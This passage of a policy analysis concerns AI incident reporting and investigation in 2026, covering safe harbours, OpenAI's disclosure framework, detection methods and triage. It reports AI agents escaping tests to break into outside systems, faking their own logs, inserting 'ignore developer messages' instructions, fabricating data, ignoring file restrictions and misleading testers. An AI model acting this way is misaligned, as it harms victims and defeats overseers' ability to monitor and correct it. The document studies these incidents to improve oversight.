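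### Whether a safe harbour protects negligence

A serious objection to promising developers complete immunity for incidents they report is that they could skimp on safety without risking a fine. There is no good answer to this objection. Suppose a developer saves money by leaving its test machines connected to the internet, and an agent gets out and damages a hospital's records. The developer reports it the next morning and pays no fine, while a competitor that spent the money on a proper barrier gets no reward.

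A promise of leniency works better with conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, describes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, though some serious or bad-faith cases get neither. The audit requirement matters most here because a company that never checked its test network would not qualify, which reduces the temptation to avoid looking for incidents.

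Repeat offenders can lose protection too, as they do under ASRS. It is debatable whether Anthropic's visa applications would count as a repeat of the incidents at Irregular. The office would need a rule for what counts as a repeat before a second incident happens.

A government can also waive a fine without cancelling what the company owes its victims. The hospital in the example could still sue for the cost of restoring its records. This weakens the safe harbour, because companies would still fear lawsuits, but otherwise the hospital would have to pay that cost itself to give the developer a reason to report.

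Fines that nobody collects don't deter much either. In the invented calculation above, without a safe harbour the company stays silent and the government learns about one in five such break-ins. With a full safe harbour, the government gives up the $15 million fine and learns about all of them. That exchange looks good if other developers are likely to make the same mistake, and worse if the incident was a one-off caused by obvious carelessness.

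Exceptions create uncertainty, however, because a company deciding whether to report can't know how an official will later interpret "bad faith". The law should therefore give examples of bad faith, and somebody outside the investigating team should decide quickly whether a report qualifies. Fines should be lower for prompt first-time reports, but the duties to pay compensation and repair the fault should remain.

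### OpenAI's own disclosure rules

OpenAI did not wait for a government to set all of the rules. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new reports. Misalignment here means that a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the process works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
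2. Safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12.
4. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.
5. An employee who wants to disclose a case and loses the argument can appeal to senior leadership.

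The six reports cover events that would fall far below California's threshold. An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its summaries of earlier work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys, and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In a third case, agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

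These are the kinds of near miss and minor incident that an office would struggle to legally require labs to report. OpenAI also says it leans towards disclosure when it isn't sure how important an event is. Disclosure could still come long after the event, as at least one of these dated from the previous October.

The framework is weakest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. Complex cases that involve other organisations will generally go on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline. The Medicare intrusion would probably have been put on this track. OpenAI also chooses the track, and therefore its own deadline.

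Appealing to senior leadership would not have helped with the takeover of the German wiki, because the leaders already knew about it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article adds that the case didn't fit neatly into either the security breaches or the serious harms in the EU's code of practice. An employee who had failed to persuade leadership to report it would have needed a channel outside the company.

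Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and hoped that OpenAI's framework would inform regulation. As a modest addition to it, OpenAI could send the government office a monthly list of every case that staff had flagged, including those it decided not to publish, with a one-line reason for withholding each of these. The office could then ask about any that seemed odd.

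### Universities, institutes and evaluation firms

Most reporting laws apply only to developers of very large models, and New York's also exempts academic research at universities. A graduate student using a good open-weight model, which anyone can download, might accidentally release an agent onto the internet and have no one to report it to.

Evaluation firms also have reasons not to report. Their customers are the developers, their contracts may require secrecy, and a firm that reports an accident might lose its next job. Yet one firm can see problems across several companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had incidents connected with Irregular, so if Irregular had spotted the problem and reported it early, a single notice might have alerted all three. Similarly, the firm whose test led to the probing of Epoch AI's website would have been well placed to explain it.

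Small organisations need a simpler procedure than OpenAI does. Each university or institute could name one person to receive reports from its staff and pass them to the office. The safe harbour should cover the researcher as well as the institution, because a student who expects to lose their place on a degree course for reporting an incident won't report it.

Biology laboratories offer a precedent for using grant conditions to reach institutions that AI law does not. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes potentially dangerous life-science research with nuclear power, aviation and frontier AI development as work that poses extreme risks to national security. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long made biosafety reporting a condition of its funding. An institution that takes NIH funding for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic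 material must report significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. The requirement covers all such research at the institution, even if someone else pays for it, and NIH can suspend funding if the institution breaks the rules.

AI funders could use the same clause. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute funds outside alignment research through its Alignment Project. It could require grant holders to report control incidents and near misses, and would not need new legislation to do so.

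Private evaluation firms might not take public grants, but they often need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer's contract could require the firm to report its findings to the developer and the office on the same day. Developers might prefer to hear first and decide for themselves whether to tell the office, so the law should void any contract term that stops a tester from contacting it.

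Neither condition applies to a privately funded laboratory that works with open-weight models. Biosafety law deals with a similar gap by tying the duty to report to the possession of dangerous material. American laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds them, must notify the government immediately of a theft, loss or release and send a form within seven days. A comparable AI rule could cover anyone who runs internet-connected agents with their safeguards removed, though officials would have trouble identifying who was running them.

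Grant conditions can also discourage reporting. Funders will rarely cut off a university's funding because the penalty is so drastic, while a researcher who needs another grant next year has plenty of reason to hide an accident. Funders should promise in writing that a promptly reported accident will not count against the next application, and keep the people who read the reports away from the panels that award grants.

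## Detecting accidents that nobody reports

Safe harbours and grant conditions help only when somebody knows about an accident and is willing to report it. OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare intrusion in June, because nobody there had noticed it. An AI incident office therefore also has to look for incidents itself.

### Sources an office can watch

| Source | What it catches | What it misses | How late it is |
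|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Failures that reached the press | Events inside laboratories, and many outside the English-speaking world | A day to many months |
| The OECD's news monitor | The same, from news in many countries | Anything the news does not cover | One to four days after the news |
| Injured third parties | Break-ins, damage and false statements | Victims who notice nothing, or do not suspect an AI system | Hours to months |
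| Security agencies | Attacks on governments and infrastructure | Accidents without an intrusion, and whatever stays secret | Often not until an investigation ends |
| Government tests of models | Dangerous capabilities | What agents do on a developer's own servers | Sometimes before any harm |
| Outside researchers | Patterns that no single victim can see | Private systems and deleted traces | Weeks to months |

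The public AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study comparing 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that databases built on press reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. This bias matters especially for fraud, because scammers often imitate people or institutions that only a local audience would trust (AI Incident Database, review of early 2026).

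In a more specialised collection, the share of incidents involving real harm depends on which sources are included. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for events involving AI agents. They found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. In 336 of these, a generative AI system had itself acted, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved real harm. A single website supplied 75 of the 336, none with real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as failure rates.

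*The OECD's monitor.* The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automatic monitor on top of a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works like this:

1. The news service groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
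2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the most common answer decides the event's label.
4. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of new entries a day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another. It is also developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, using its common reporting format.

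An office can use the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as a free daily alert, but should not use its total number of entries as a measure of danger. In early December 2026, its roughly 19,500 entries included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Another entry combined a real breach of Canadian government networks with a test on a simulated network in Britain. The monitor can also split one incident into several entries, because it stops adding articles to an event after four days. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it, so the admission could have become a new entry.

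*Injured third parties.* Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The agents had left plenty of evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that they took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Few victims have a security team that can analyze such evidence.

New York's office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the office must ask why the incident qualifies, and a hospital with damaged records can't know, for example, whether a model deceived its developer. An office should let victims describe what they saw, and its staff should determine the legal category.

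*Security agencies.* These agencies hear about serious intrusions that victims don't publicise. According to an entry in the OECD's monitor, CISA has responded to several cases of hackers using AI agents to attack US federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. People directed those attacks, so they were not control incidents. But security agencies could help detect control incidents by passing on reports of any intrusion that seems to have no human attacker behind it.

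*Government tests.* Testing is the only source in the table that regularly gives a warning before anything goes wrong. In the British test, with their safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 models found their way through a well-defended simulated company network without human help. An office that hears of such a result knows what to look for in real networks. A reassuring result may be less informative, because training by trial and error can reward a model for misleading its testers.

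Researchers can find some unreported incidents in the conversations with AI systems that users post online. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used these posts to look for scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that people did not intend. The study analysed more than 183,000 transcripts from X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so publicity alone probably doesn't explain the increase, although greater use of agents might. The method needs no cooperation from developers, but it misses companies' private use of agents and anyone who doesn't post. The OECD's monitor has one entry for the whole study, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

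### Declaring phases, as public health agencies do

A rising number of reports can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) shows how badly a count of entries can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in conversations with US users. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the number of harmful conversations they described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries covered whole groups of users. The researchers treat such figures as a minimum and estimate the amount of use separately.

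Public health agencies have the same difficulty with disease, since many sick people never see a doctor. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow their solution, which is to declare what phase an outbreak has reached without claiming to know the exact number of cases. They propose six phases for each type of AI incident:

1. *No evidenced occurrence:* nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody looked.
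2. *Rare occurrence:* cases appear now and then.
3. *Rapid expansion, unmitigated:* incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. *Endemic, unmitigated:* incidents settle at a high level, and countermeasures have made little difference.
5. *Endemic, mitigated:* incidents continue, but less often or with less harm.
6. *Rare, mitigated:* incidents are uncommon and minor because controls work.

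In the first two phases an office might only keep watch, whereas the third and fourth call for investigators straight away.

The data came from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. Abraham and colleagues corrected the counts for late reporting, for the amount of use and, where it mattered, for media attention. They then gave each month a provisional phase based on how high the risk was and whether it was rising. A panel of experts who know the technology would make the final declaration.

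Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the method, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles their cars drive. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match). Phases based on the database matched those based on the state's records in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Reports of incidents with self-driving cars also arrived 170 days late on average.

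This is strong evidence against substituting press reports for compulsory ones. The evidence that experts can correct the problem is much weaker. Abraham and colleagues used the press reports to identify moments when the risk changed, such as when the self-driving company Cruise arrived and when it withdrew, but they had already seen the state's data. A proper test would give the press reports to a panel that hadn't seen that data.

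They also studied 296 deepfake incidents. No official count exists for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the popularity of eight free deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After adjustment for use, the risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. Under their own six-phase rules, the label would have been "endemic mitigated", but they made a judgement to declare deepfakes "endemic unmitigated", the more cautious label, because no intervention had clearly reduced the underlying risk.

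An office tracking control incidents needs something like California's mileage figures for cars. Each quarter, it could ask every frontier developer how many agent runs it had carried out and how many of those had internet access. Without these figures, the office couldn't tell whether a rise from five incidents to ten meant that safety had got worse, or that a developer had run ten times as many agents and become safer.

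### Estimating how many incidents nobody has found

An office with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many are missing from both. The method, capture–recapture, was first used to count animals. Ecologists mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose that labs report 40 incidents in a year and outsiders find 30, and that 12 appear on both lists. Outsiders found 12 of the labs' 40, or 30%. If they also find 30% of all incidents, their 30 finds must be 30% of the total:

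estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs reported it | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Labs did not report it | 18 | **42** | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The office has seen 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 more are on neither list. These numbers are small, so chance can change the estimate a lot. A standard correction for small samples gives an estimated total of 97 incidents, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129.

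That range accounts for chance, but not for errors in the formula's assumption that the lists are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to find an incident whether or not a lab reports it. This assumption is often wrong, because a dramatic break-in is likely to end up on both lists and a quiet one on neither. Google disclosed what Gemini had done when a newspaper asked about it, so a single discovery could have put the same event on both lists. This kind of dependence inflates the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

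The next table shows how large the error can be. Within each row the lists are independent, but every list is more likely to include conspicuous incidents.

| Type of incident | True number | Labs report | Outsiders find | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 22 | 20 | 11 |
| Quiet | 180 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 220 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, so the formula again gives 100. But the true total is 220, so 162 incidents are on neither list, rather than the 42 the formula implies. The office could not detect this error from the lists' totals.

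The estimate can also be too high. Labs may mostly report what happened on their own networks, while outsiders find what reached public websites. If that cut the overlap to six incidents, the estimate would double to 200 even with a true total of 100. Poor record-keeping has the same effect, because an office that fails to recognise two reports as the same incident will count too few matches.

Estimating the number of each type of incident separately can help. In the example, this gives 22 × 20 / 11 = 40 conspicuous incidents and 18 × 10 / 1 = 180 quiet ones, which is correct. However, the second figure depends on a single match, and one more would halve it to 90. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies this approach to real overlapping reporting systems, dividing deadly incidents into groups before estimating how many no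 system recorded.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on a closely related problem, counting an AI agent's actions when its logs are incomplete. Theodoro repeatedly shut down parts of a logging system while replaying agents' recorded sessions, then compared the estimates with a complete hidden record. The estimates used two types of log and a third kind of evidence, the state in which the agents had left the system. With all three, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, compared with only 10 of the 277 when the estimates used the logs alone.

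Theodoro also simulated ways for the method to fail. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible trace, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. An office should therefore choose lists that come from different kinds of evidence, such as developers' reports and victims' server logs. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would make a poor pair because both rely on the press. Even a good pair can't reveal incidents that neither list could have included, so an office should publish several estimates under different assumptions rather than a single total.

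### Too many alerts

Developers and the companies that use their models see far more than any outsider, but they may not recognise an incident in the data they collect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains why incidents are hard to recognise. AI providers typically run fast automatic filters on every conversation, run slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodically search old logs. Each method produces alerts that a person may have to read.

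When incidents are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even if it makes few errors. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions in a month, and ten contain a real incident. Its detector flags nine of the ten, but also flags one in every thousand harmless sessions. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. If they make the detector less sensitive to save time, they will miss more incidents.

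Automatic detection also leaves large gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users may never trigger an alert. Signs of one incident can be divided among a model's developer, a cloud company and the business that built the final product, with nobody responsible for combining them.

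Companies have no common scale for deciding which alerts are serious, so their figures are hard to compare. AI also has no widely used system for tracking near misses. An office could start by asking developers to report each quarter how many alerts they received, how many a person checked, how many proved real, and how many incidents people found without an alert. The office should visit a developer that reports no incidents but has, say, 50,000 unread alerts.

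### Open models and independent agents

Frontier developers can't report accidents they have no way of detecting. For example, the developer of an open-weight model receives no logs when people run it on their own computers. Matias and Zhang describe this problem in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a summary of a memo they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to New York's law.

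They consider a June 2026 experiment more worrying than the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, there might be no AI company to report it or switch it off.

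Agents also reach the public in large numbers without any new frontier model. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's Muse agents, released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

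Matias and Zhang argue that New York's threshold for training resources is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is, and that the law should account for how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. A small model with access to a company's payments could do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They also want reporting to cover every organisation between the model and the user.

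That proposal would greatly increase the number of organisations with a duty to report, and a small business that installs a free agent may not understand the duty, let alone comply. But a few types of business in the chain can each observe many agents. Cloud companies rent out the computers, download sites distribute the models, and payment firms see agents' purchases. An office could require reports from those businesses first and let small users report voluntarily. It would still miss capable models running on private computers, and would have to rely on victims and security agencies to learn about them.

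### Working out whose agent it was

After an incident, an office has to establish whether an AI system was involved, which model it was and who was running it. The victim's records may be enough to establish only the first. A website's logs contain an internet address, an account name and a series of requests. The address may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers, many of them using the same model, and the account may belong to someone other than the operator. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and used some of them in the attack.

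An agent could carry an identifier, much as a car carries a number plate. In the simplest version, every website the agent visits would see who operates it. Anyone harmed by the agent would know whom to contact, but websites could also combine their records and learn almost everything a person did through an agent, including what they read about an illness or a political party.

A more private version would give the agent a different random code for each site. The company providing the agent would keep the key and reveal the operator to the office only after a credible report of harm. This still creates a sensitive record that thieves or a future government might want. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company removes names from its data. Short retention periods and a court order for each request would reduce that danger but would also slow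 investigations.

The agents that most need identifying are the least likely to carry a code. Someone running an open-weight model can remove the code, and an agent using a stolen password looks like the password's owner. Websites might respond by blocking all unlabelled traffic, which would put pressure on people who browse anonymously to prove that they are human. Requiring every agent to carry a code would therefore greatly reduce privacy and identify mainly well-behaved agents.

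Two narrower measures look better. One is a search on request, in which a victim gives the office the times, addresses and commands it recorded, and the office asks every large developer to check its own logs and answer within a day. This requires no new records about the public. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious on its own network, so a quick request might have saved most of those three days.

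The other is to label every agent that a developer or evaluation firm lets onto the internet during a test. These agents don't act for private users, so identifying them doesn't reduce the public's privacy, and tests caused most of the known incidents of 2026. The tester's network should attach the label, since an agent might leave it out. Anthropic had let its model use live websites, so Philadelphia's police could have learned from a label that the false murder tip came from an Anthropic test. A label would not reliably identify an agent that escapes through a hole the tester doesn't know about, as OpenAI's did.

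## Sorting reports, investigating accidents and following up

An office might learn within a day whose AI agent broke into a hospital's server, using the hospital's records and a quick search by developers. The office must then decide how much work to put into the case, usually based only on a short first notice.

### Acknowledging and scoring reports

Every report should get an answer within an hour, day or night. CISA already does this for computer break-ins at federal agencies. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, CISA replies with a tracking number and a risk rating based on, among other things, how badly the incident disrupts the agency's work, what information it exposes and how hard recovery will be.

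An AI office could copy the tracking number unchanged, but a severity rating based mostly on damage would put nearly all known incidents of 2026 near the bottom. The rating should also reflect the harm that could easily have resulted, whether the agent hid its actions, and whether other developers use the same setup. The office should rate incidents itself, because the US agencies advise each developer to set its own severity criteria.

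Four levels would be enough to begin with. This is one possible version:

| Level | What puts a report here | What the office does first | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Agents are still active on someone else's systems, or lives are at risk | Telephones the operator and likely victims | Hugging Face, before its staff stopped the agents |
| Serious | An agent entered outside systems or hid its actions, but has stopped | Orders the operator to keep all evidence, and opens an investigation | The Australian Medicare portal |
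| Minor | Small harm, or a near miss with an obvious cause | Sends written questions with a deadline | The Philadelphia police tip |
| Routine | A familiar fault that affected nobody outside | Records it and looks for repeats | The faked screenshot of a web application |

Staff need to sort reports using the definition of a control incident that NSA wrote with NIST and CISA, which includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer. An NSA press release (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". An official who relied on the press release could discard a report of something like the forbidden internet access that a team at OpenAI saw in May, even though it might be a valuable warning.

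Anthropic's model submitted visa applications in May and again in August. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such recurrences count as one incident or many. For triage, the office can treat them as one case, as long as the file shows that the fault came back after three months. Someone should also reread the routine reports as a batch every week or two.

Reports can also sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did. A law that brings in more reports makes this worse if the government hires nobody to read them. In slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against assuming that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability". The warning is sound, although the Forum's members would prefer fewer mandates. An office could guard against this by sending any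 report left unopened for an hour to a more senior official, and by publishing the age of its oldest unread report every quarter.

### Sending a warning before the cause is certain

An emergency warning can be three sentences long, covering what to look for, what to do now, and what the office doesn't yet know. If Anthropic had told an office about Irregular's open test machines on the day it learned of them, the office could have asked Irregular's other customers that afternoon to check theirs, even without knowing how the misunderstanding arose.

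The warning will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that asking ten developers to disconnect their test machines for a day costs them $2 million in total, and the office thinks there is a 10% chance that the same fault exists elsewhere and would lead to $50 million of damage (these numbers are invented). The expected damage is $5 million, which is more than the cost of disconnecting, so the office should send the warning even though it will probably prove unnecessary. The office can't send such warnings every week, because developers would start to ignore them. Officials should therefore record how each warning turned out and tell the recipients when it was a false alarm.

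### The ten US practices

The developer should already be responding to the incident while the office decides what to do. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides the developer's response into five stages and ten voluntary practices.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Staff and organisations that are ready to respond |
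| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying the government. 10. Sharing information publicly |

The developer's job includes saving records as evidence and writing an after-action report on the causes. Before it lets agents run again, it must check that its barriers hold and strengthen them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the agencies want senior executives, once briefed on the risks, to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project.

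The recovery practice might have mattered most at OpenAI. An executive who had to approve the restart after the July outage would have had a reason to ask what caused it and whether anyone else had seen anything odd.

Once notified of an incident, the developer contacts the people affected and the government, then tells the public what it can. Companies should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Without a binding deadline, a developer could follow these practices in good faith and still take as long as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal.

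The practices build on general advice about computer security incidents, which NIST (2025) revised in April of that year. Work on adapting that advice to AI began before the summer's incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, IR 8621, which records what more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere said at a meeting on 14 May. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It identifies several areas where work remains:

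- updating the general incident guidelines
- helping model developers to prepare
- monitoring and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- settling who is responsible for what among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users

These are participants' views from a meeting held two months before the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI Incident Management*, the presentation that opened the subject at the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm caused by an AI system's use or malfunction. The break-in was in the second category for OpenAI, but to Hugging Face's security team it looked like an ordinary attack on a company's servers. The second category requires harm, so it would leave out near misses, which the October practices include.

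Robert Saul, a speaker from Amazon Web Services, went further. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), he wrote that every phase of traditional incident response, from preparation to the review afterwards, "requires rethinking" when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. He is right about evidence, but the claim seems too strong for some of the phases, since disconnecting a machine from the internet works much as it always did.

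### Securing the evidence

In a serious case, the office should send a preservation order on the first day. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record that investigators need. Technical records show what the agent did, what its task was and what permissions it had. Organisational records show who approved the test, which safeguards the company had documented and how staff were supposed to escalate warnings. Investigators could not have learned from logs alone that two teams at OpenAI each had half of the relevant information.

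Stopping the agents can destroy evidence, as OpenAI's repair of its internal service did. The agencies' October recommendations include using single-use machines, which stop agents leaving notes for each other. But deleting such a machine after a test also deletes its records, unless the developer has already copied them elsewhere. If a short delay is safe, staff should cut the agents' network connection, then copy the machine's contents before shutting it down.

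A developer may also have plenty of logs that are useless to investigators. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* lists common faults: records that arrive too late, lack important details or carry unreliable timestamps. AI agents may also fake parts of their activity logs, as METR found OpenAI's agents had done, so investigators need at least one record that the agent can't edit. Sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway, as the agencies advise, would provide one as long as the agents can't bypass the gateway.

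Under an arrangement called zero data retention, some model providers don't store what customers type or what the model answers, with some exceptions. On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people told the AI system to do and what it did. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that the guidance covers zero data retention but creates no new legal duty.

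A company now has one more reason to keep records, because missing records may count against it. But its lawyers may notice that the records could help a prosecutor. A clear rule on what to keep would work better than leaving each company to guess. The rule could be strict for AI agents being tested, for example requiring companies to keep full logs for two years, and much looser for the public's conversations, because storing them for long would threaten privacy.

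The office should also prepare to collect evidence itself. The US government's 2025 AI plan mentions "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to an incident. For an AI office, a kit might contain encrypted storage, clean laptops and a list of the files to request from each large developer. Ideally, the office would test the list with the developers before anything goes wrong.

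### Working out the causes

Investigators can rerun an AI accident, which aircraft investigators can never do with a crash. They put the same version of the model, with the same tools and instructions, in a sealed copy of the original environment and change one thing at a time. In the Hugging Face case, they might remove the message board, tell the agents how OpenAI would mark the test, or close the route to the internet. If the agents still try to break out without the message board, the board was probably not essential.

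One rerun proves very little, because agents given the same task don't always do the same thing. In the accident at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents acted on outsiders in about 8.2% of runs. At that rate, investigators would need 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once:

1 − (1 − 0.082)³⁶ ≈ 0.95

The same arithmetic applies to repairs. Ten clean runs after a developer changes something are weak evidence that the change fixed the problem, because all ten would be clean about 43% of the time even if the change had done nothing. A capable model may also detect that a rerun is a test and behave better, so investigators should compare the results with logs from normal use.

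The final report should state how sure the investigators are of each cause. One classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues review sorts AI failures by technical cause and marks each cause as "known" or "potential". An office could adopt those labels immediately, to keep other developers from mistaking a plausible guess in an interim report for an established fact.

### What the voluntary inquiries of 2026 found

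The inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in uncovered much, including the warnings that OpenAI had missed, the training run in which agents had begun to share data, and the faked logs. AISI was equally open about its own accident. These results are evidence that companies and laboratories can examine themselves honestly.

Congress still has no answer to its questions about the network logs from Irregular's tests. A full account of those tests would need records from Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and any of the four could refuse to provide them to a voluntary inquiry.

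No one has established how common these events are. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This is a possibility rather than an estimate, and investigating a single incident could not confirm it or rule it out.

Critics quoted by Johnson also object that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on METR, Redwood Research and a few other small organisations instead of established incident-response firms. The objection is partly unfair because OpenAI did take advice from CrowdStrike, and a firm that specialises in break-ins may know little about how training shapes a model's behaviour. An investigation needs expertise in both security and model training. But METR and Redwood worked with OpenAI's consent, and an outside group that depends on a developer for access has some reason to avoid offending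 it.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Investigators will have the same problem. They should use a different company's model to search the logs, and have people check a random sample of what it marks as harmless.

### Requiring independent investigations

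GovAI wants lawmakers to change the rules in seven ways:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
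7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

The third would change the most. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but no European rule required an independent investigation.

The case for the recommendation is very good on two points. An independent investigator with legal powers could have demanded the network logs that Anthropic didn't discuss with Congress, and could have examined Irregular and its customers together.

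An investigation might not have prevented the next incident. If one had opened when Anthropic disclosed the incidents at Irregular, it would have been at most a few weeks old when Anthropic's model sent the visa applications in August. Only a quick interim recommendation, such as keeping every test off the live internet until someone had checked the monitoring, could have arrived in time. Anthropic did not cut off live access until October.

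"Sufficiently serious" also needs a definition, especially for near misses, where nothing serious has happened yet. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call most events minor. The office could instead require an independent investigation whenever an agent enters an outsider's systems, tampers with its own logs, or repeats a failure that the developer said it had fixed. Each year it could also select a few other near misses for independent investigation, based on what investigators might learn from them. The developer could investigate everything else, with the office reading the after-action report and asking questions.

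Investigations can be more or less independent of the developer. A developer can hire an outside firm and agree with it on the questions, which is cheap but leaves the developer in control. The office can choose the firm and set the questions while the developer pays. Or the office can use its own staff. The second arrangement is probably the most realistic for a new office, because few people have the skills and many of them work for developers. It also exposes the investigators to some risk. The FTC is already investigating METR, which might make other research groups hesitate to help with the next inquiry. The law should protect outside investigators who act on the office's instructions.

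### The European Commission as investigator
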